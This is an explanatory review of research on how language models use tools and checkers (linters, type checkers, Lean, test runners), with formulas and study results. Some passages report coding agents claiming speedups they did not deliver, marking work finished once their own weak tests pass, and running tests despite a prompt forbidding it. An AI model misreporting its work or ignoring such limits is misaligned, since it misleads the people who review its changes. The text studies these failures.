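Before its first call, a model has little information about a tool beyond its description. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, give two reasons why a description may not reveal how the tool behaves. The description may be incomplete or wrong, or the behaviour may be too complicated to describe. For example, even the developers of a search engine can't predict how it will rank pages for every query.

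A model can fail even at easy tasks when it isn't told what arguments a tool takes. Hallinan and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini simple functions with proper descriptions but no information about the arguments. Both models scored zero because they kept calling the functions without arguments. When GPT-5 rewrote the descriptions after observing calls and their returns, the success rate rose to 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation.

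In a chess test of tool choice, GPT-5 had to pick one of four programs on each turn, which specialised in the opening, the middlegame, the endgame and the late endgame. Without useful descriptions, it picked the best one 23.5% of the time, about the same as chance. Descriptions rewritten from experience raised this to 40.1%, and accurate ones to 64.4%, so GPT-5 still chose wrongly on more than a third of turns even when told what each program was for. In a search task with very hard questions, accurate descriptions raised GPT-5's score only from 21.8% to 27.8%, and most of its failures there had causes other than poor descriptions.

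An error message can supply what the tool's description left out, if the model uses it. In one example from TOUMAII, Granite-4.1-3B had to continue a conversation in which a weather tool had already rejected the city name "Lisbon" because it required "Lisboa". The field name "city" gave no hint that only Portuguese names would work, but the error message did. The message, in Portuguese, was that the city couldn't be found, and it included a pointer to a list of valid locations. The user suggested trying the correct name or the coordinates, but Granite sent "Lisbon" again.

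The smallest model that Pötzsch and colleagues tested failed mainly by not calling the tool, which accounted for up to 75% of its faulty responses. Wrong arguments were more common with larger models. All of these models are small, and the researchers chose them because they make many mistakes. They also counted any departure from the reference call as a fault, so some of the faults may be valid alternatives.

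### Whether rewarding right answers teaches need-based calling

Developers often train tool use by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a tool call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns the reward, so training could teach the model to call tools when it needs them.

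Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, worked this out for an idealised case. For a given question, let *I* be the share of attempts that use a tool, *C* the accuracy of those attempts, and *D* the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is then *A* = *IC* + (1 − *I*)*D*. Suppose that the probability of each attempt grows in proportion to its reward (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus *A*. The share of attempts that use a tool then changes at the rate *I*(*C* − *A*), and substituting for *A* gives:

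**d*I*/d*t* = *I*(1 − *I*)(*C* − *D*)**

A reward for correct answers trains the model to call the tool more where calling makes it right more often, and less where calling makes it right less often. If the model is right 95% of the time either way, its rate of calling doesn't change, whether it always calls the tool or never does. So the reward should remove harmful calls but leave useless ones. Zeng and colleagues make the similar point that if nothing counts against a call, even a tiny improvement in the chance of a right answer justifies one.

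An experiment by Hu and colleagues fits this prediction. They first trained three copies of a small image-and-text model on worked examples with different numbers of tool calls, then gave all three the same answer-only training. After both stages, the copy trained on single-call examples called a tool on 75% of test questions, yet it scored 67.7% both with tools and without them. Before the answer-only training, the copy trained on examples with four or more calls scored 20 points lower with tools than without. Afterward, it called a tool on only 5% of questions and scored less than three points lower with tools than without.

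Other experiments give mixed results on how often models call. Zeng and colleagues found that answer-only training raised Qwen2.5-7B's calls from 2.2 to 6.8 per competition problem. They regard this as overuse, but the model's score on one set of these problems also rose from 10% to 40%, so some of the extra calls were probably useful. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports a smaller rise on arithmetic puzzles, from less than one call per attempt to about one, while accuracy improved. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model under answer-only reward stayed near one call per question. These totals don't show whether models call when they need to, because that depends on which questions get the calls. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) gives more direct evidence, reporting that answer-only training reduced the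 harm from calls more reliably than it increased repairs.

Changing the reward can reduce needless calls or increase them. A small bonus for right answers that involved a call, tested in the same study, also increased calls on questions that the model already solved without the tool. Zeng and colleagues instead subtracted a little from the reward for every call. This cut calls from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 2.8 to 1.1 in a 32-billion one, while average accuracy changed by about one point in either direction. But this penalty also applies to useful calls. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises only calls that a second model judges unnecessary, but that model judges by what "a competent model" could answer, and a weaker model may still need the tool. *ToolVision* (2026) avoids this by first measuring what the model in training can do with and without tools,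 and then rewarding tool use only where it helps.

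## Linters, type checkers and proof checkers: what a passed check shows

Even a well-chosen call to a checker returns a verdict on one property of the output, and that property is seldom correctness itself. This Python function should apply a discount to a price:

```python
"""Price calculations."""

def discounted_price(price: float, percent: float) -> float:
    """Return the price after a discount of the given percentage."""
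    return price * percent / 100
```

For a price of 80 and a discount of 25%, it returns 20, the size of the discount, instead of the correct price, 60.

The linter Pylint checks for missing documentation, badly named variables and some likely mistakes, and finds none in this function. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression produces, such as a number or text, and verifies that every operation receives a kind it accepts. The function passes because it takes two numbers and returns a number, as declared. A security analyser such as Bandit or Semgrep checks for constructions that often make programs vulnerable, such as running a user's text as code, and finds none. None of these tools compares the result with what the function is supposed to return.

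A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. It could expose a mistake in a function's output, but only if someone first wrote a formal statement of what the function should return.

### False alarms and missed errors

A false alarm is a report of a problem where there is none, and a missed error is a fault that the check passes. How much they matter follows from the formula for net gain. Suppose a check flags a share *s* of the wrong outputs and a share *f* of the right ones, and the model revises only what the check flags. If it mends a fraction *q* of the flagged wrong outputs and spoils a fraction *b* of the flagged right ones, the repair rate is *sq* and the break rate is *fb*. With accuracy *a* before the check:

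**net gain = (1 − *a*)*sq* − *afb***

Missed errors limit the first term because the model isn't prompted to fix them, and false alarms increase the second because they can lead the model to change correct work. If *s* equals *f*, the check flags right and wrong outputs equally often, so using it is no better than choosing outputs to revise at random, and any gain comes from the revision itself. Feedback can therefore improve correctness only to the extent that the check distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones. A detailed message can raise *q* by showing where a fault lies, but only for faults that the check detects.

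In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) measured how much Semgrep and Bandit alerts reveal about a program's security. They compared the alerts on working Python programs with a separate assessment of whether each program was secure. The table covers programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and is calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Benchmark | Working programs that were insecure (%) | Insecure programs flagged, *s* (%) | Secure programs flagged, *f* (%) |
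|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus (security tests) | 62 | 4 | 2 |
| BaxBench (live attacks on web applications) | 41 | 32 | 36 |
| RiskyPy (a language model as judge) | 45 | 94 | 86 |

The analysers missed nearly all the insecure programs in SecEvalPlus but caught nearly all those in RiskyPy, where they also flagged most of the secure programs. RiskyPy should favour the analysers, because it includes only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution.

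### Repairing what a linter reports

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write programs for 470 Python tasks and then revise each up to ten times. Before each revision, they inserted some of the Bandit and Pylint findings into the code at the relevant lines. They scored every version by the number and severity of its remaining issues, giving security issues the most weight, and kept a new version only if its score was at least as good. A version that failed any test got the lowest possible score.

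The results below are for the setting that showed GPT-4o up to five issues at a time.

| Share of programs | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| With a security issue (Bandit) | 44.6 | 14.9 |
| With a readability issue (Pylint "convention") | 85.8 | 11.4 |
| With a reliability issue (Pylint "warning") | 57.1 | 13.1 |
| With a maintainability issue (Pylint "refactor") | 13.1 | 1.3 |
| With a likely fault (Pylint "error") | 20.6 | 13.6 |
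| Passing all tests | 37.2 | 47.5 |

The share of programs passing all tests rose by about ten points, but the linters may have contributed little to that. When a program failed its tests, the next prompt included the details of the failure. The loop also rejected any revision that broke a passing program, so the break rate on those tests was zero by design. Without a run that had the tests but no linters, we can't tell how much each contributed.

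The other rows have a different weakness, which is that Bandit and Pylint guided the revisions and also measured the result. Of these measures, Pylint's "error" category is the closest to correctness, and it improved much less than readability did.

One of the study's examples shows how a repair can remove an analyser's warning but break the program. GPT-4o had written a function to count the rows in a SQLite database table. Bandit warned that the function pasted the table's name directly into the query, which can let an attacker insert commands. GPT-4o replaced the name with a placeholder, the standard fix, and Blyth and colleagues describe the issue as resolved. But SQLite accepts placeholders only for values, not for table names, so the new query fails every time, and the function catches the error and returns no count.

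### Security alerts while the model writes

Loops like this one rewrite the whole program each time. Lunghi and colleagues tried a method that uses less computation, in which the harness runs Semgrep whenever the model finishes a line. If an alert appears, the harness deletes the code back to an earlier point, adds the alert to the model's context, and lets the model continue. The Comment version inserts the alert as a code comment beginning "I will avoid this issue". The Steering version adds it to the user's message with a recommended fix, which the model may ignore if it conflicts with the task.

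These two methods used 0.9 to 1.9 times as many output tokens as writing the program without guidance, while methods that revised whole programs used up to 24.1 times as many. Using fewer tokens didn't always take less time, since running the analyser after every line made Steering 3.4 to 9.6 times slower than the baseline with DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

The table shows that model's results on RiskyPy. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its own program without an analyser. In FDSP, it proposes several fixes from a Bandit report and tries each one. PromSec uses a second neural network to guide the rewriting.

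| Method | Works (%) | Secure (%) | Works and secure (%) | Works with no alerts (%) | Output tokens (× baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.3 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 10.0 | 1 |
| Comment | 81.3 | 60.3 | 45.7 | 22.4 | 1.9 |
| Steering | 82.2 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 57.1 | 1.7 |
| FDSP | 77.6 | 86.8 | 66.2 | 53.9 | 9.8 |
| PromSec | 77.6 | 59.4 | 44.7 | 8.2 | 24.1 |
| Self-Refine | 89.5 | 72.6 | 63.5 | 26.5 | 18.3 |

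Steering raised the share of programs that were both working and secure, but lowered the share that worked at all by 14 points. Self-Refine raised the first share by nearly the same amount without an analyser, as the formula predicts when *s* and *f* are almost equal. Steering also supplied recommended fixes that another model had written in advance. These may explain part of its gain, because Comment passed on only the analyser's message and did worse than the baseline.

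Neither of the two Qwen2.5 models in the study improved significantly with any method. For the 72-billion-parameter model, Steering cut the share of programs that worked from 82.6% to 62.6%, and the share that both worked and were secure from 34.7% to 30.6%.

These methods look far better when judged by the analysers' own alerts. Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, covering four analyser-guided methods and three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share of working and secure programs rose significantly in only two. The security verdicts are uncertain, because two experts who labelled 50 of the programs agreed on only 66% of them, and the model that judged security agreed with each expert on just over 70%.

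Guidance worked best when a small, local change could fix the problem. One Semgrep rule flags Python's standard XML parser, which can usually be replaced with a safer one by changing an import. Under this rule, steering solved 30 of DeepSeek's 99 cases and broke two, and for Qwen2.5-72B it solved nine and broke six. This was the only rule with a net gain on more than one model. Another rule flags `eval`, a function that runs text as code, and removing it can mean writing a small interpreter to do the same job. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 cases under that rule and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B solved two of 63 and broke 23.

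Some alerts flag code that the task requires. The BaxBench specification requires the web server to be reachable from outside its container, and a Semgrep rule flags the setting that allows this. In 79 of 83 cases where the original application worked, the models removed the setting, although the prompt included an instruction to put the task first. The server then starts, but nobody can reach it. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%. The share that attackers could exploit also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, partly because the attacks couldn't reach the servers either. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such alerts before they reach the model, since an instruction to ignore them isn't enough.

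### How much of the analysis to leave to the model

Semgrep and Bandit apply rules that people wrote in advance. Other analysers answer questions about a particular project, such as whether a user's input can reach a database command, and somebody has to turn each question into a formal query. Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, compared three ways of sharing that work between a model and ordinary code, using 20 questions about two Java projects and an analyser called Joern:

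- The model wrote the query itself in Joern's query language.
- The model filled in a form with a few fixed fields, and ordinary code turned the form into a query.
- The model worked as an agent, calling five analysis tools for up to ten steps before writing an answer.

Qwen 2.5 72B got 58.3% of results right with the form, 43.3% by writing queries and 25.0% as an agent. The three methods ranked in the same order for the two small models with complete results. As an agent, Qwen 2.5 72B used about eight times as many tokens as with the form and solved no question that it couldn't solve with the form. It sometimes drew wrong conclusions from a long, partly relevant list of results, and sometimes kept exploring until it ran out of steps.

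The form had an advantage because Narasimhan wrote the code behind it to cover every question in the benchmark. The agent also faced stricter marking because it answered in free text. A more tolerant comparison raised its score to 35.0%. The models are old and the benchmark is small. Still, when developers know what kinds of question users will ask, it seems sensible to have the model interpret the question and leave the query to ordinary code.

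### Type checkers and compilers

A compiler's rejection is much stronger evidence of a fault than a linter's warning, because a program that doesn't compile can't do its job. Compilers therefore rarely raise false alarms about correctness, and their main limit is the errors they miss. *Trellis* (Du, Ou and colleagues, 2026) checked C, C++ and TypeScript code as the model wrote it and had the model rewrite from a point before each error. With Nemotron 3 30B, the share of files that compiled rose from 84.4% to 94.9%, and the share of tests passed rose from 61.2% to 68.0%. The share of tasks fully solved rose only from 11.2% to 12.6%, which could be chance. Two other models also made significant gains in compiling and in tests passed, but not in tasks solved. Code that compiles may still contain other faults, and one is enough to fail a task.

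A type checker's error report is most useful when the type error is the program's only fault. In *Type-Error Ablation and AI Coding Agents*, Krishnamurthi and Flatt (2026) planted a single type error in each of 60 short programs. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model repaired 33.5% of them when it saw only failed tests and 52.8% when it first saw a full report from the type checker. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved only from 92.8% to 95.7%, as it had few failures left to fix. Of the Qwen model's repairs that passed the type checker, 97.9% also passed every test. Krishnamurthi and Flatt acknowledge that this figure may be due more to the study's design than to type checking, because the programs had no other faults. The discount function has no type error, so a type checker would not help repair it.

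Python programmers may omit type declarations, which leaves a type checker with less information. *Type Checking in Agentic Workflows* (2026), from the team behind the type checker Pyrefly, reports that type checking raised agents' success from about 80% to 84% on Meta's internal code, where most of the code declares its types. On open-source projects with few declarations, it made no meaningful difference, and agents often worked on type errors in neighbouring code instead of doing the task. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and type checkers, so the declarations may not be the only reason the results differed.

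### Proof checkers

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect check. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. A rejection is less conclusive, because the idea may be sound but written in outdated notation.

Even so, the error messages from such a check may not help a model much. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) tested two models on proving hard competition problems in Lean, varying what the prompt included about an earlier failed attempt. Some prompts contained an error message from a different problem, matched for type and length, to test whether the message's content mattered. Each model had four attempts per problem in each condition.

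| What the prompt added to the problem | Qwen3.6-27B, solved of 167 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Only an instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
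| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with another problem's error message but no proof | 47 | 32 |

Both models did worse when shown their own failed proofs. They often copied the failed proof, DeepSeek-Prover in 61% of attempts. For Qwen, adding the correct error message recovered most of the loss. It helped more than the wrong message, so its content mattered. Most of that recovery came from 50 problems where the failed proof used syntax from an older version of Lean and the error message showed this. But no form of feedback did reliably better than starting afresh. Lean also checked the fresh attempts and identified the successful ones, so its verdict was valuable even where its error message added little.

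Stronger models may make better use of the messages than Qwen, which ran with its reasoning mode off, or DeepSeek-Prover, which is small. *LEAP* (2026) compared 128 independent attempts at each problem with a single attempt followed by up to 20 revisions based on Lean's feedback. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate was 20.0% with independent attempts and 36.6% with revisions, even though it had far fewer tries when revising. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, a model specialised in Lean proofs, didn't benefit. The ablation in *OProver* (2026) is weaker evidence for feedback. Success on one benchmark fell from 91.8% to 87.7% without Lean's messages, but that version also lost all its later rounds of attempts.

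Lean checks a proof against the formal statement it is given, which may not be the intended one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. (A compact set of real numbers is one that is bounded and includes its boundary points.) One version is faithful. Another omits the condition that the set isn't empty, which makes it false, so no proof of it would pass. The third is more dangerous because it is true but trivial. It amounts to the claim that for every point *y* in the set there is a point *x* where the function is at least as large, and choosing *x* = *y* proves it. Lean would accept that proof, even though it doesn't show that the function attains a maximum.

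Such mismatches are common when models translate mathematics into Lean. *Aria* (2025), an agent for this task, revises its translations using the compiler's feedback. On a benchmark of difficult statements, these revisions raised the share of translations that compiled from 19% to 69% and the share that were accurate from 14% to 44%. More than a third of the translations that compiled after revision were still wrong. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) deals with this problem by counting a faithful statement as progress even without a proof, and withdrawing an unfaithful one even if it has a proof.

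Proofs about programs have the same limit. Suppose someone asks for a proof that `discounted_price` never returns less than zero or more than the original price, for discounts between 0% and 100%. Rounding aside, the faulty function meets this condition, so a proof checker would accept the proof. To rule out the answer of 20, the statement being proved has to require that the result equal the price minus the discount.

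## Test runners: why running code often changes little

A test can cover the requirement that the other checks on the discount function left out. The line `assert discounted_price(80, 25) == 60` runs the function, compares the result with 60 and fails, because the function returns 20. Unlike a linter, a test runner compares what a program does with what somebody wanted it to do, so it should be among the most useful tools for a coding agent.

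Agents typically run tests after writing a patch and revise the patch until it passes or they give up. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench and found an average of 8.8 test runs per issue, ranging from 2 to 19 across combinations of agent and model.

In SWE-bench, the agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the project from before the developers fixed it. It doesn't receive the tests that grade its patch. Some of these check the behaviour described in the issue, and others check that the patch has broken nothing else. The resolve rate is the share of issues for which the patch passes all the grading tests. The agent can run the project's existing tests and write its own, but passing those doesn't count towards the resolve rate. Two commonly used subsets are Lite, with 300 issues, and Verified, with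 500 that people screened for quality.

### Taking execution away

Lin and colleagues measured how much agents lose when they can't run code. They took the first 100 issues from each subset and three agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much weaker model. Each agent attempted every issue under five conditions, which makes 3,000 attempts:

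- **None:** the prompt told the agent not to run tests, and the researchers didn't install the libraries that the project needs to run.
- **Budget of one** and **budget of three:** the prompt gave the agent that many test runs.
- **Cost reminder:** the agent could run anything, but the prompt asked it to keep costs in mind.
- **Unrestricted:** the prompt set no limits.

The table shows the resolve rates.

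| Agent and subset | None (%) | Budget of one (%) | Budget of three (%) | Cost reminder (%) | Unrestricted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Lite | 63 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 |
| Claude Code, Verified | 64 | 64 | 65 | 67 | 67 |
| Codex, Lite | 74 | 68 | 69 | 71 | 73 |
| Codex, Verified | 73 | 72 | 73 | 71 | 75 |
| OpenCode, Lite | 7 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| OpenCode, Verified | 13 | 17 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

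For the two commercial agents, unrestricted execution raised the resolve rate by an average of 1.25 points over no execution. None of the six differences was statistically significant by McNemar's test, which uses only the issues an agent solved under exactly one of the two conditions. Claude Code solved 15 such issues with execution and 11 without it, while Codex solved six with it and five without.

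When Claude Code could run code, it solved 21% of the issues it had failed without execution, but failed 9% of those it had solved. The net gain was only two percentage points because it had already solved nearly two thirds of the issues without running code, so the 9% applied to a larger group. Some of these results would probably have changed in any second run, even without execution.

For Claude Code, the savings from not running code were much larger than the losses. It used 56% to 62% fewer tokens and finished in about half the time. Codex saved less than 14% of its tokens.

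Despite the ban on running code, Claude Code still tried to run tests about 0.8 times per issue, and roughly half of those attempts returned a usable pass or fail. Without the ban, it got about five usable results per issue. Lin and colleagues therefore repeated the Verified issues with test commands blocked in Claude Code's settings. It resolved 63 of the 100 issues, compared with 67 when unrestricted.

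A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. To show that two conditions are equivalent, a study has to rule out any difference large enough to matter, and Lin and colleagues set that threshold at five points. Only the comparison for Codex on Verified met this standard. They acknowledge that 100 issues per comparison were too few to establish equivalence in the other five. On Verified, Claude Code did three points better with execution than without it, and the gap was four points when software enforced the ban, so a modest benefit remains quite possible.

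OpenCode did best with a budget of one test run. It produced a patch for about three quarters of the issues, compared with only about half when execution was unrestricted. Lin and colleagues suggest that test output otherwise crowds the model's 65,000-token context, but fewer test runs can't explain the result, because OpenCode largely ignored the budget. It attempted 11 to 13 test runs per issue, about as many as when unrestricted, and used at least as many tokens. Something in the wording of the prompt may have kept the model working towards a patch.

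### Why the results seldom changed the patch

Lin and colleagues looked at three reasons an agent might run code: to find the bug, to improve a patch, or to learn that a patch is wrong.

Claude Code and Codex seldom needed to run code to find the right file. On issues they failed both with and without execution, they still found a correct file in 85% to 91% of cases, and execution changed that rate by less than two percentage points. On issues they solved both ways, they edited at least one correct file more than 95% of the time, but this is weaker evidence because a patch that fixes a bug usually touches the file containing it.

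The commercial agents also revised little, making one edit and no further changes in 54% to 66% of attempts. Even with unrestricted execution, Codex changed its code after a test run in only 31% of attempts, while Claude Code did so in 68%.

The agents' tests often didn't reveal that a patch was wrong. Claude Code's tests passed at least once on 81% of the issues that it failed both ways and tested a patch for. For Codex, the figure was 100%. The final patch didn't necessarily pass the agent's own tests, but these agents clearly often got encouraging results while working on a patch that the grading tests would reject. OpenCode's tests, by contrast, passed at least once on only 11% of such issues, so it usually had evidence of failure but couldn't act on it.

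The study's limited data on complicated bugs suggest that execution doesn't help more with them, though one might expect it to. Of the 13 Verified issues whose official fix had at least four separate changes, Claude Code solved six without execution and three with it.

Another possible explanation is that the models remembered the projects, since SWE-bench issues and their fixes have been public for years. Lin and colleagues found that only 24% of Claude Code's patches and 1% of Codex's were identical across the two conditions, so word-for-word recall is unlikely to be the main reason. A vaguer familiarity could still reduce the need to run the code. They also point out that OpenCode's model finished training before SWE-bench Verified appeared, but Verified is a selection from the older SWE-bench, so its issues were already public. Running code may well help more on private or very new projects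 than it did in these tests.

### Tests that agents write for themselves

A project's existing tests often pass despite the bug, so many agents write new ones. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied test writing by six models on all 500 Verified issues. Each model ran in a simple agent that used only shell commands. GPT-5.2 wrote test files for 2.4% of the issues and resolved 71.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them for 83.6% and resolved 74.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and resolved 63.4%.

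Models differ in more than their testing habits, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompt for four of them. They asked two models that wrote fewer tests to write more, and two that wrote many to stop writing them.

| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Issues gained | Issues lost | 95% interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | 27 | 27 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
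| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | 17 | 22 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | 43 | 56 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | 48 | 57 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

GPT-5.2 followed the instruction and began writing tests for 93% of the issues. It used 20% more output tokens and solved exactly as many issues as before, though not the same ones. Each condition had only one run per issue, so chance may account for much of the change in which issues it solved.

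The two models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer issues. Neither drop was statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues warn that the intervals include meaningful losses and that the results don't establish equal effectiveness. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens, and DeepSeek used 33% fewer. This comparison is narrower than the one by Lin and colleagues because agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code in the shell.

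Tests that a model writes for its own code may add little because they can repeat the code's mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly believes that `discounted_price` should return the amount of the discount. It writes `price * percent / 100`, then tests it with `assert discounted_price(80, 25) == 20`. The test passes because the code does what the model intended, but the correct result is 60, the price after the discount. A model that never thought of an empty list when writing a function is also unlikely to test one. An independent tester makes mistakes too, but is less likely to make the same ones.

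The content of the tests fits this account. For the five models that regularly wrote tests, 52% to 60% of the assertions compared a result with one exact value, which the model had to supply. The test files also contained far more lines that print a value than lines that check one. For issues that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, it wrote about 20 print lines and five assertions per issue. Printing a value can help a model understand unfamiliar code, but it exposes an error only if the model recognises the value as wrong.

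The problem persists in newer models. Cuadron and Gupta's *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 programming requests. Each request built on the code the agent had left from the previous one, and hidden tests graded every step. The agents reported a request as finished once their own tests passed, but those tests barely reduced the chance of an error. The models were also poor at judging code by reading it, and were right 53% of the time when asked whether a finished implementation was correct.

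Some tests never run the code they accompany. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, examined pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project) from five coding agents and measured coverage, the share of changed lines that the tests execute. Where agents had changed both code and tests, their tests increased coverage in only 22.5% of the Python pull requests and 35.9% of the Java ones. In many of the other Java pull requests, coverage could not increase because existing tests already ran every changed line. In Python that was rare, and three quarters of the pull requests without an increase had added tests that missed the changed lines. Error-handling code had the lowest coverage, with more than 80% of its lines never run in either language.

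A test can also replace the part of a program that the model misunderstands. Programmers often replace a real service, such as one that handles payments, with a mock that returns a preset answer. If the model is wrong about what the real service returns, it can build the same mistake into the mock, and the test will pass. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, found that 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. They didn't measure how many of those mocks were wrong.

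### Tests that pass without the fix

*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests in which agents claimed to make software faster. The researchers reran 30 that maintainers had accepted, choosing ones that changed a test and that they could get to run. Eighteen delivered a real improvement, three improved speed less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the software slower.

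The researchers then ran the tests from each pull request on the old code. The tests could run in 28 cases, and in 17 of those they all passed. The old code was slow but not wrong, so tests that check what the program returns should pass on it. But such tests can't show that the program became faster, and only two of the 30 pull requests had a test that failed on the old code because of its speed.

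One test did measure time, but its limit was too loose to catch most slowdowns. A Copilot fix to the build tool Rsbuild came with a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.041 milliseconds, so the function could become more than 2,000 times slower and still pass.

Of the 30 accepted changes, 14 altered what the software does on inputs that their tests didn't cover, and their descriptions didn't include this. In one Java library, the agent replaced a step-by-step search with a binary search, which is faster but needs the entries in order. The new version can't find a key if the user added the keys in descending order.

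An agent can guard against part of this by running each new test on the old code first. A test that passes there gives no evidence that the fix worked. Cuadron and Gupta use the same check in their benchmark, leaving out any request whose new tests already pass on the old code or still fail on the developers' own solution. The check doesn't catch a misunderstanding shared by the fix and its test, because a test that checks for the wrong result will also fail on the old code.

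### The limit on trying until something passes

If one patch fails its tests, an agent can write another, and keep going until one passes. How often the accepted patch is correct depends on three quantities. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *t* the share of correct attempts that pass the tests, and *f* the share of wrong attempts that pass. (In the last section, *f* stood for false alarms. Here it measures missed errors.)

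A single attempt is correct and passes with probability *pt*. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − *p*)*f*. If the attempts are independent, the first one to pass is therefore correct with probability:

**accuracy of accepted attempts = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]**

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts raise the chance that at least one passes, without making a passing attempt more likely to be right. Accuracy therefore has an upper limit that no amount of computing can raise.

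Suppose that 30% of attempts are correct, that correct code always passes the tests, and that 20% of wrong attempts also pass. Choosing among the attempts that pass can then raise accuracy to at most 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 68%.

| Maximum attempts | Correct patch accepted (%) | Wrong patch accepted (%) | Nothing passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 14 | 56 |
| 2 | 47 | 22 | 31 |
| 5 | 64 | 30 | 6 |
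| 10 | 68 | 32 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 68 | 32 | 0 |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the first five attempts. After that, only a better test helps; halving *f* to 0.1, for example, raises the ceiling to 81%. But if every wrong attempt and the test share the same misunderstanding, *f* is 1 and the ceiling is *p*, the accuracy of a single attempt without a test.

An agent's successive revisions of a patch aren't independent attempts, so the formula applies only loosely. An error message may make the next version more likely to be correct. But an agent that adjusts its code until particular tests pass may also become more likely to pass them with wrong code. Finding out whether revising works better than starting afresh requires comparing the two at equal cost.

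In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how accurate a model can become by generating programs until one passes the tests. On two sets of short programming problems, they used each benchmark's original tests to accept or reject programs, and a much larger set of tests to decide which accepted programs were correct. The accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models couldn't have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

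They also considered cases where accepting a wrong program does damage. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, and sometimes zero, even if computing costs nothing. The formula alone doesn't predict this, because with a fixed *p* the tenth attempt is as good as the first. It happens because problems differ in difficulty. Easy problems tend to pass early, so those still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

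The models were older and people wrote the tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open how the results would change if a model wrote them. But the ceiling follows from the arithmetic and applies to any model whose tests sometimes accept wrong code.

### When the agent can run the grading tests

Running code helped much more in a system at Meta, where the agent could run the tests it had to pass. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) describe an agent based on Meta's Llama models that repairs code after a test fails. They evaluated it on 123 real failures, with and without feedback from test runs and from static analysis tools such as linters.

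| Feedback to the agent | Solved in one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in five (%) | Typical steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 46.3 | 6.8 |
| Static analysis | 34.1 | 49.0 | 8.4 |
| Test runs | 43.9 | 61.0 | 12.2 |
| Both | 42.3 | 58.5 | 11.8 |

Running tests raised the share of failures solved in one attempt by about 15 points, or 19 of the 123. Static analysis alone raised it by less than six points, and combining it with tests gave no improvement over tests alone.

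This result probably differs so much from the SWE-bench ones because the agent runs the same test that grades it. Unless the tests are unreliable, a patch that fails the grading tests also fails the agent's check, so *f* in the ceiling formula is zero and the ceiling is 100%. The agent still left more than half of the failures unsolved in a single attempt because it found no patch that passed.

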